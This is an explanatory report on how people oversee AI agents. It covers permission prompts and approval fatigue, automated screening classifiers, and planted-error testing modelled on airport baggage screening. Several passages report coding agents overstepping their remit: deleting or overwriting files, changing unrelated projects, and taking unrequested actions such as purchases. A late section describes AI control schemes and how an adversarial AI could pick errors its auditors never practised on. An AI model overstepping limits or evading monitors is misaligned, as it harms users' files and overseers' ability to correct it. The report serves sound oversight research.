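Coding agents write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Most ask permission before certain actions, which lets the user step in during a task. One task can involve hundreds of actions, so even if only one in ten needs permission, the user has to answer dozens of requests. For most users, reviewing the agent is also secondary to getting their own work done.

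Each request also gives the user very little information. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, describe a prompt to run a project's setup script. The command is two words long and looks routine, but its effect depends on everything inside the script. Long commands are no easier to read. When the researchers asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to make simple changes to files, it wrapped the changes in commands of up to 330 characters. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, found that most prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line. A user who answers enough of these prompts may stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

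### Anthropic's usage records

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate alone does not show carelessness, since most requests may be harmless. The rate also leaves out actions that users are never asked to approve. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off, and 62% of users have either used that setting or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

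Users are much more critical of plans, in which Claude lists what it intends to do before starting, and reject 39% of them. This suggests that people read plans and are willing to object to them. It is not a rate of errors caught, because some of the rejected plans were probably sound and the user wanted something different.

### The test with dangerous commands

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

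They stopped the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, an AI model that allows or blocks each action, and it blocked 937, or 89%. The published figures on where the two disagreed are enough to work out the full results:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

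If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the total caught would have risen only from 937 to 943. The testers stopped about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, which makes a person a weaker backup than one would expect from the 13.6% figure.

Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the drop could reflect who was still answering prompts by then. People who click through prompts quickly may reach more of them, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous command at random.

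The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose from a bad command. Developers might be more careful with their own files. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more alert than usual.

Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier in this test. In an earlier Anthropic evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions. At that rate, about a third of sessions with 100 actions would include at least one false block. That is tolerable if Claude can usually find another way to do the task, as Anthropic says it can.

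The earlier evaluation also used 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of these, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test left out any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's history.

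Anthropic sells Claude Code, designed the test, and used the results to justify making automated screening the default for most individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It also has a commercial interest in letting agents work longer without interruption. Moderate flaws in the test would probably not reverse a gap as large as 14% to 89%, but an independent study of developers working on their own projects would be more convincing. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that screening is better than constant approval, but notes that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

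Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated screening. But users chose the setting, possibly according to the task. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety system flagged more harmless sessions under automated screening, the percentage for that setting would be lower even if the screening prevented no harm.

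### What changes with experience

Experienced users give Claude Code more freedom, but they also interrupt it more. According to Blockchain News's summary of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. Interruptions also rise with experience, from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

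As they gain experience, these users seem to move from approving each action to monitoring the agent and interrupting it. That could be a sensible use of attention, but experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, on which more goes wrong. The records do not show whether they interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic notes that Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to suit preferences they already had.

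*Habituation at the Gate* (2026), an independent study, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, while the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Better or simpler code does not easily explain this trend, which correlated with reviewers' experience rather than the date. The proposed changes did not get smaller, and the approval rate for code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period.

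The study interprets this as habituation under a growing workload. Reviewers might instead have learned which agents to trust, in which case they could reasonably approve more and comment less. To tell the two apart, researchers would need to know how many of the approved changes were faulty.

### Damage reports and what developers say

Public reports of damage show what can happen when review fails. Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 reports of agents misusing their access to files, published between February 2024 and March 2026. The reports covered 13 products and included 158 incidents of confirmed harm. The rest described security flaws, some of which researchers had shown to be exploitable.

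Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the request. Some involved both. Among the cases of damage or data exposure with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly irreversible and 31% were easy to repair.

The study cannot show how often agents cause damage or how often prompts prevent it, because a user who refuses a dangerous command has little reason to file a report. It is more useful for showing what kinds of protection were missing. For example, 42% of the reports of damage or exposure involved files outside the project the agent was working on, which a user thinking only about the project may not expect.

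For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but after many similar requests "stopped caring".

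People probably overstate how carefully they read prompts. In a screening survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who use agents said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn against software that infers what a user wants from past approvals. A person who has clicked "allow" fifty times may have been tired or in a hurry.

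Interviewees also described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and the agent changed others as well. A permission system can enforce the limits a user sets and still allow changes the user didn't intend.

### Approving plans instead of steps

Approving a plan replaces many small decisions with one larger one, which the user makes before the agent has changed anything. The user can also judge a plan against what they wanted, whereas judging a command requires knowing what it does. The 39% rejection rate fits this explanation, although nobody seems to have measured how many bad plans people catch.

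The main weakness of reviewing an agent's plan is that the agent may not follow it, or may carry out a reasonable step badly. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi warn in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that experienced developers treat a plan as a faithful guide to what the agent will do. An agent carrying out a sensible plan to "remove unused files" could still delete a file that someone needed.

Checkpoints during the task would catch some of these errors. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to confirming only at the end. But people's preferences have poorly predicted which review designs work, and too many checkpoints would bring back the original problem.

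### Asking only about serious actions

In the survey, 77% of developers said they check requests more carefully when approval would let the agent change or delete something or gain wider access to the computer, all of which could do lasting damage. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts should state whether an action can be undone and how.

The software then has to recognise which actions are serious. Deleting the only copy of a file may be a disaster, but the command can be identical to one that deletes a file with a backup. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had an AI sort 120 software tools by what they could do, such as spending money or deleting data. If a user had forbidden one of these kinds of action, the system would have failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it.

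Yan also tested whether people make better decisions when they receive fewer requests. 113 people who did not work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, including buying a $25 airport lounge pass and reading private messages. One group was asked to approve each action. In the second group, an AI allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

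| | Approve every action | AI screening | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Unrequested actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The AI passed all seven unrequested actions to the participants, along with only three of the eleven necessary ones. This selection was nearly ideal, but reducing the number of requests from 18 to 10 did not make participants stricter, and they approved almost half of the unrequested actions.

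The rules gave even less protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. This postponed most decisions, and participants then usually said yes. Writing the rules may have made them feel already in control, but the experiment did not test this.

Some of these approvals were reasonable. Most participants in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes, which may have been too short for approval fatigue to matter much. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, which weakens comparisons with that group. Even so, the results give designers reason to doubt that people will make good decisions once the software has selected the right cases.

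### Showing effects and making them undoable

If a prompt cannot explain what a command will do, the software can run the command and show its effects, provided the user can still reverse them. Zhong and colleagues built a prototype that keeps an agent's changes separate from the original files. After each command, the agent receives a list of the files that changed and can restore an earlier version. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and decides whether to keep them. The prototype still asks before the agent opens sensitive files, because nobody can undo disclosing a password.

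They tested it with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also damaged files. Claude noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one, a tool meant to check code for mistakes had deleted two files, which Claude recognised as odd. In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the changes as normal, but the original files were intact and the user could have rejected the changes.

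On 112 routine tasks, the prototype reduced requests to the user from 0.9 to 0.4 per task, and the success rate was 99%, compared with 98% without it. The result is promising because the design both reduces interruptions and limits the damage from a mistake.

However, a program simulated the user in these tests, so they do not show whether people would have rejected the three harmful changes that Claude accepted, which might look normal to a person too. The projects contained at most 41 lines of code, and a final list of changes is much easier to check at that size than when an agent has edited 200 files. Undoing file changes also does not recall an email the agent has sent or reverse a payment it has made.

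Designers can also limit the consequences of careless approval. In the prototype tested in *Options, Not Clicks*, choosing "Always Allow" gave the agent permission only within a set boundary, whereas the standard version gave it unrestricted use of the tool. The boundary protects people who will click the button anyway, which seems more realistic than expecting them to stop.

### Automated screening with escalation

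Claude Code's screening system allows some low-risk actions immediately and sends the others to a classifier. A quick check looks for possible danger, and a slower one examines whatever the quick check flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive explanation cannot influence the decision.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. This seems better than sending every blocked action to a person. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. About five out of six blocked actions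 would be harmless, so a person who had to decide on all of them might soon start approving them out of habit.

Screening also makes it harder for users to know what rules apply. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents. It found that the commercial products often made users choose between frequent prompts and automated reviewers that offered little transparency or control. An organisation that adopts screening should therefore at least keep a record of what the classifier allowed and blocked for later review.

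### Reviewing an AI's work after the fact

Reviewing records afterwards removes the time pressure, but it can be dull. Over three months, Faas and colleagues studied the eight tutors who reviewed a learning assistant's chats with students. The assistant only answered questions, but people who check logs of agents' work may face similar problems. If each tutor had reviewed only the required minimum of five conversations a week, they would have covered roughly a fifth of the 2,493 interactions.

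The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface so that tutors could filter conversations, save them for later, share them with colleagues, receive comments on their feedback and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and less revealing hints.

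Tutors particularly liked the filter, which let them choose more interesting conversations, and the sharing feature, which gave them a sense of community. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered, because the assistant did not keep changing in response to it. Reviewers could also miss errors if they use the filter to avoid dull conversations. An organisation could prevent this by assigning some conversations at random.

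The tutors also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. One tutor noticed that they had called something a problem in one chat and wanted the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can reveal such disagreements, but someone with authority over the system has to set the standard.

The study covered eight tutors and only about three weeks on the new interface, so it gives a detailed account of one workplace, not a general estimate. It did not measure how many of the assistant's errors the tutors caught. Its most practical lesson is that reviewers need to find out what happened to their corrections.

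### Do agents push people out of the loop?

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues extend Bainbridge's point about fading skills to AI agents. They argue that using agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them, and so makes supervisors less likely to notice errors and more likely to approve.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a plausible but hypothetical feedback loop, which they do not measure in a deployed agent. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train new models, they may reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. These would make careful review harder, and so make approvals even less reliable.

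Automated screening seems to take this process further by removing decisions that people used to make. But habitual approval was arguably never oversight. If people stop about one dangerous command in seven, and one in twenty late in a session, removing the prompts takes away little protection. It may even help by ending the pretence that someone is checking.

That reply is convincing for routine commands, at least if Anthropic's results hold up elsewhere, but it is a weaker argument for leaving people with nothing to do. The classifier still misses some dangerous actions, and when it hands control back after repeated blocks, the user has to make difficult decisions about work they may not have followed. Anthropic itself recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, so they need to remain able to do so.

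Mitchell and colleagues propose that agents finish a logical unit of work and present all the related changes together, rather than prompt constantly, and that they require explicit verification before consequential steps. Under their proposal, employers would schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. Employers would also plant known errors in the agent's output and give reviewers who miss them rest or retraining.

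Mitchell and colleagues argue that explanations cannot replace a reviewer's attention and judgement, because using an explanation takes the same attention and judgement as checking the work. They therefore reject the common objection that better explanations and logs would be enough. They have not tested their proposals together, and they acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could use the results to rate staff, which would give reviewers a reason to look vigilant instead of being careful.

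## Planted errors and skill tests during live work

Approval records rarely show which approvals were mistakes. An organisation can fill this gap by planting known errors in live work. Airports have done this for many years. Their screeners hardly ever see a real bomb. They often take only about six seconds to examine an X-ray image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019).

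### Threat image projection

The airport method is called threat image projection. The X-ray machine stores images of guns, knives and bombs. Now and then it adjusts one to fit the image of a real passenger's bag and merges the two. The screener clears the bag or sends it for a search, as with any other bag. The machine records the decision, and the screener gets immediate feedback.

Over time, this produces a hit rate for each screener. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has a similar rule. Airport security directors must check the scores every month and retrain anyone below a secret target, according to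 *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

The TSA may replace a test image that almost everyone spots, and it reassesses images that many people miss in case they are unrealistically difficult.

A testing programme can also stop without anyone in charge noticing. The projection software did not work with new X-ray machines at some US airports, so staff switched it off for an extended period. Some older machines could not upload their results automatically, and staff did not always upload them by hand. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of airports sent in no results, and GAO found that the TSA had no process for checking that every airport had reported. An auditor should therefore confirm that planted errors are still reaching reviewers before looking at the scores.

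### Why people miss rare targets

The main reason for planting weapons is that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed this in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. Cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

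The effect can be much larger for extremely rare items. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's study of a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) found in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* that trained screeners miss rare targets too.

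*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one, by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from harmless items (d') did not change consistently. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, so the average may be too high, but the direction of the shift is clear.

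Reviewers can miss many more errors just by becoming less ready to object, even if they can still tell correct outputs from errors equally well. For example, a reviewer who catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 10% of correct outputs has a d' (a measure of the ability to tell the two apart) of 2.12. If errors become rare and the reviewer grows so reluctant to object that they wrongly reject only 2% of correct outputs, the same d' implies that they catch only about 53% of errors.

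Feedback can make this worse. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments that gave feedback after every decision, probably because most of that feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Threat image projection instead gives feedback on planted weapons, which reminds screeners that there is something to find.

### What planting does to detection

Planted targets help people find real ones, at least in simple tasks. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to look for a T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the displays. When the researchers mixed 50 planted Ts, with feedback, into 250 ordinary displays, students found more of the ordinary Ts without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, planting raised the hit rate from 68.0% to 75.6%.

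The benefit did not extend to kinds of target that the researchers never planted. In one experiment, 67 students looked for both Ts and Os, but the researchers planted only one kind, and the students got no better at finding the other. This may be because planting changed where students looked first. Eye tracking in the later experiment showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target the researchers planted most often, but did not examine more of each display.

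In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) had less success with planted targets in simulated mammograms. Real targets appeared in 4% of the images, and planted ones raised the total to 44%. To keep the workload equal, the researchers compared one reader who received planted targets with two readers who did not. Planting raised both hits and false alarms and left d' about the same, so they advised against a clinical trial. With only 14 first readers, the experiment could have missed a moderate improvement, but it suggests that planting may just make reviewers more willing to object.

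Planting errors can be worthwhile if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. But planting also changes the behaviour it measures. If an AI errs in 1% of outputs and an employer plants errors in another 2%, reviewers meet errors about three times as often. Their hit rate is a fair estimate only while the planting continues. An employer who plants errors for one month and then stops should expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors in the other eleven.

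### When a planted weapon looks fake

Riz à Porta and colleagues tested how realistic projected weapons look. They had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 images from that airport, where screeners detected an average of 88% of projected weapons. In 17% of the images, the weapon was in an unlikely position, for example apparently passing through the heel of a shoe. In 15%, it lay at an odd angle to everything else. The screeners also judged that 26% showed an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Altogether, 34% of the images had at least one of these problems.

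The problems were much more common when the machine projected a weapon onto loose items in a tray (65%) than into a bag (8%). A cluttered bag gives the software more places to put a weapon convincingly. Airports could therefore project weapons into bags more often, although they still need to project some onto trays so that screeners keep checking the trays.

Unrealistic images can inflate the hit rate because screeners may notice the flaw instead of the weapon, or immediately see a gun that a real attacker would have hidden. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, they must have caught about 82% of the others to average 88%, so the flaws they could identify added at most about six percentage points. Flaws they noticed but couldn't name could have added more, and a library that lacks the weapons attackers use could be much more misleading.

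The scores are more reliable for comparing screeners with one another. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite evidence that people who do better on projected weapons also do better on a certification test. But screeners can also get a high hit rate by sending too many bags for a search, so an airport also needs to count how many harmless bags each person rejects.

### Covert tests with physical objects

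Threat image projection tests only whether a screener notices a weapon on a screen. In a covert test, someone carries a fake weapon or bomb through the checkpoint, which also tests the equipment, the procedures and the search that follows an alarm.

In 2015, testers from the US Department of Homeland Security got 95% of their test items past airport checkpoints. Slashdot's *US Airport Screeners Missed 95% of Weapons, Explosives In Undercover Tests* describes a case in which an alarm sounded, but the officer who patted the tester down missed a fake explosive taped to the tester's back. The department's inspector general, John Roth, told Congress that technology, procedures and people had all failed, according to TechYes' *TSA screening ineffective homeland security report 2015* (2015).

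The 88% detection rate for projected weapons and the 5% rate in covert tests are not directly comparable. They come from different countries, and an object taped to someone's back never appears in an X-ray of a bag. Covert testers may also choose methods they expect to work, as an attacker would. Still, the contrast is a good reason not to treat success at one step as evidence that the whole process works. For example, a reviewer may correctly reject an AI's output, but the software may send it anyway.

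Later US results are harder to assess because the government keeps them secret. TheBlaze's *TSA screeners failed to detect most test weapons in undercover operation* (2017) reports that an unnamed source told ABC News that year that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The inspector general's public summary (DHS OIG, 2017) confirms only that the tests found weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures.

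The most recent known round of covert tests led to a report in November 2025. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* describes how the department restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders. About five months later, the TSA had not formally responded. Even when the right people can see the results, they may act slowly. In 2019, GAO found that the TSA had no time frames or milestones for fixing weaknesses that covert tests had exposed. An organisation that tests its reviewers should decide beforehand who will receive the results and the deadline for responding.

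The TSA's own covert tests probably overstated how well its screeners performed. Local staff ran most of the roughly 6,500 tests a year, and a contractor then repeated the same type of test at 40 airports. Screeners did worse on the contractor's tests. Officials suspected that screeners had recognised some of the local testers, and at seven of the ten airports that GAO contacted, officials had trouble finding testers whom the screeners did not know. The gap between the local and contractor results narrowed after headquarters began discussing the contractor's findings with local managers.

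### Planting errors in AI review

Gan and Gan, who modelled how checking skills fade, also propose measuring those skills with planted errors. An organisation first specifies the kind of error that reviewers must catch. For an insurer, this might be an AI refusing a valid claim because it misread the policy's start date. For research written by AI, Gan and Gan suggest an inappropriate statistical test, a sign error, or test data that has leaked into the training data.

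The organisation then needs cases in which experts have independently confirmed the right answer. Otherwise, a case with no planted error might still contain a real mistake, and a reviewer who spotted it would be wrongly marked as raising a false alarm. The organisation inserts errors into some of the confirmed cases and leaves the others clean. The clean cases show whether a reviewer also rejects correct work, since someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

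Planted errors should resemble the ones the AI makes. Staff who invent errors may produce obvious slips and leave out the misleading cases that fool both the AI and its reviewers. A file of the AI's past errors is a better source, especially errors that a reviewer approved and someone discovered later.

No planted error should take effect, whatever the reviewer decides. An insurer could use copies of closed claims and have its software block any letter or payment they trigger. It should keep a list of the planted claims where reviewers cannot see it, and check every day that none has taken effect. It also has to keep the reviewers' colleagues from phoning the customer or otherwise acting on a planted claim.

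Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is similar to this method, but it used hired testers. Gan and Gan have not yet tried their protocol on reviewers at work, so its practical difficulties are largely unknown.

### Scoring the test

Suppose a claims reviewer rejects 70 of 100 planted errors and 5 of 100 clean cases. The hit rate is 70% and the false-alarm rate is 5%, so

d' = z(0.70) − z(0.05) = 0.52 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.17.

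With 100 cases of each kind, the standard error is about 0.25, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.7 to 2.7. That is precise enough to distinguish a competent reviewer from one who is guessing, but not to detect a gradual decline. If the reviewer caught 60 planted errors six months later, with the same number of false alarms, d' would be 1.90, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second test of the same size, the hit rate would have to fall to about 43% for the drop in d' to be statistically significant.

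Most of the uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because five false alarms are too few to estimate a rate well. With 400 clean cases instead of 100, the standard error falls to about 0.17. An organisation can also average d' across reviewers. For ten people who each took the original test, the average would have a standard error of about 0.08, small enough to detect a moderate decline in the team.

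Testing a reviewer with planted errors takes time. A reviewer who checks 200 outputs a day, 2% of which contain planted errors, would need 25 working days to see 100 of them. Planting errors more often would shorten the test but raise the error rate even further above that of ordinary work.

The score can also mislead when reviewers differ in how readily they object. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, asked 31 airport screeners to reject bags more readily than usual. Their d' fell, although their ability had presumably not changed. A possible reason is that some weapons are much harder to see than others, whereas d' assumes that evidence varies equally for harmless and dangerous bags. They recommend always calculating a second measure as well:

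dₐ = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)], with s = 0.5.

The choice of measure can change how reviewers compare. A reviewer with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10% has the same d' as a stricter colleague with rates of 90% and 20%, but on the second measure the colleague scores 2.15 and the first reviewer 1.88. The value of 0.5 used in the second measure comes from baggage screening and may not suit other work. If the two measures disagree, the organisation should therefore be cautious about ranking its reviewers.

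### Testing people with and without their tools

Some reviewers use an automated checker, such as a program that flags suspicious claims. Gan and Gan recommend testing the same people with and without it, and testing the checker alone on the same cases. Because d' squared adds up across independent sources in their model, the claims reviewer with a d' of 2.17 and a checker with one of 2.5 should together reach

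√(2.17² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.31,

which means catching about 95% of errors at a 5% false-alarm rate.

If the reviewer and checker together catch only 88%, some of the expected benefit of combining them is being lost. The reviewer may be deferring to the checker, or the two may rely on the same clues. The test can't separate these explanations, but it measures the total loss from both. The calculation works best if the checker gives a graded score, since a pass or fail discards some information.

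Repeating the checker's test on recent cases can also reveal unnoticed failures. A program may keep running normally after the work has changed so much that its results are no longer useful.

### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

A test shows whether a reviewer can still do the job but does not maintain the skill, so some regulators require regular practice. Under US rules that Gan and Gan describe, a licensed nuclear reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming normal duties. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies, on a simulator if necessary. To fly passengers, an airline pilot must have made at least three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

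Recent practice seems to matter. In Haslbeck and Hoermann's study of 126 airline pilots, recent practice was a better predictor of how well they flew a manual approach than total flying experience was. The study was observational, so pilots who flew more often may have differed in other ways.

Encouraging practice is less useful if no one measures it. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly manually more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency could not determine how often pilots did so.

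An organisation that uses AI could combine practice, testing and supervised return in the same way. For example, a hospital could require each radiologist to read a set number of scans a month without AI, take a test twice a year, and work with a colleague after falling below the minimum. An auditor can check all of this from work logs and test scores. Unlike a general duty to "maintain competence", these rules also specify what the organisation does when someone fails.

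How much reviewers practice should depend on what they have to catch. If the insurer wants them to find 90% of errors without the automated checker and wrongly reject only 5% of correct decisions, they need a d' of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. The claims reviewer with a d' of 2.17 falls short of this, however many hours they have worked. They could catch 90% of errors by objecting more readily, but would then reject about 19% of correct decisions.

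Hours of practice are also a poor measure if people practise the wrong part of the job. Gan and Gan cite research in which pilots who relied on automation kept their hand-flying skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. Similarly, a reviewer who practises without AI only on routine cases may be unprepared for the unusual ones that arrive when the AI fails.

### Errors that nobody thought to plant

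A good score on planted errors shows only that reviewers catch the kinds of error the organisation planted. Results from Becker and colleagues suggest that the score may be a poor guide to how well they catch other kinds, because reviewers learn what to look for. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which a water bottle appeared as an extra target in 44% of luggage images. Adding the bottle did not help people find a gun that appeared in 1% of the images.

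An organisation can reduce this problem by varying the planted errors and adding new kinds as it discovers them. It can also have a second person check a random sample of approved outputs. If reviewers catch 90% of planted errors but, judging from the sample, only half of the AI's own, the planted errors are too easy or too different from the real ones.

This limit is most serious if an AI might cause harm on purpose. Researchers in AI control look for ways to use an AI safely even if it is trying to get around its safeguards. In some proposed schemes, a weaker but trusted model picks out suspicious outputs for people to examine. Gan and Gan point out that these schemes assume people will recognise an attack when they examine one. Researchers already write attacks to test such schemes, so they could also measure how many of those attacks human auditors catch. But an AI that chooses its own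 errors could avoid the kinds its auditors have practised on.

### Consent, trust and cheating

Bainbridge objected that operators would stop trusting a system whose failure rate was artificially raised. This partly applies to planted errors, since reviewers who cannot tell them from the AI's own errors will think the AI is worse than it is. Immediate feedback that identifies the planted errors largely solves this problem. Reviewers will still remember that errors turn up often, which is partly the purpose of planting them.

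Employers should also tell staff that planted errors exist, without saying when they will appear. Chen and Howe told their participants about the planted targets, reasoning that a hospital could not deceive its radiologists, and the targets still changed how people searched. Secret testing might give a slightly more natural result the first time, but staff who found out would have good reason to distrust management afterwards.

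People who know about the tests can try to beat them. Screeners recognise some projected weapons because they look artificial, and claims reviewers might notice that planted claims always have old dates or arrive on Monday mornings. Managers can cheat too if the results reflect on them. Defense Daily reported on a 2009 investigation into a message sent over a TSA network that described undercover testers and said they travelled as a couple. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes but never warned the inspector general that someone had compromised the tests.

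Reviewers are more tempted to cheat when a bad score has worse consequences. An employer could report results only for whole teams, which would protect individuals and give more precise estimates, but it couldn't then find and retrain a reviewer who misses most of the errors. A reasonable compromise is to give each reviewer's score to that reviewer and a trainer, and not use it in decisions about pay.

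## Decision records: approval rates, review times and second looks

Planted errors show how reviewers handle mistakes their employer already knows about. To find unknown mistakes, someone has to go back over real decisions, which requires a good record of how people made them.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose an insurer's AI recommends refusing a claim, a reviewer approves the refusal, and the customer complains six months later. If the record says only that reviewer 14 refused the claim, an auditor cannot tell whether the AI made a mistake or whether the reviewer had any chance of noticing it. A log that supports an audit needs at least these entries:

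| Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| The AI's output, with any score | Tell agreement from an override |
| Model version and thresholds | Separate a change in the AI from a change in the reviewers |
| What the reviewer saw | Judge whether the error was visible |
| Time spent, and whether the reviewer opened the file | Find approvals too quick to be reviews |
| The decision | Calculate override rates |
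| The reason | See what the reviewer noticed or misunderstood |
| Any later correction | Find errors that review missed |

Files change after a decision, so the log has to preserve the file as the reviewer saw it. Otherwise, if a doctor's letter arrived the day after the refusal, an auditor who opens the file today may blame the reviewer for ignoring it.

AI agents need a longer record, because an error can enter at many points before a person sees the result. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls this record "decision–action lineage". It covers the source data, recommendation, decision, action and any feedback, with an entry for each handoff between agents.

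Few organisations publish these records. The best-known figures on how often people accept a computer's recommendation come from Spanish police stations, Polish job centres and an American health insurer. All three used fairly simple software instead of modern AI, but their reviewers were in much the same position as people who review AI work.

### Spanish police and VioGén

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer marks 35 risk indicators as present or absent. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines how much police protection the woman receives.

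Officers left VioGén's risk level unchanged in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022). That figure comes from a 2014 study, but officials were still giving about the same figure ten years later, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). It describes the old version of the system. Martinez, Garcia and colleagues note that a new version, VioGén-2, started in January 2025.

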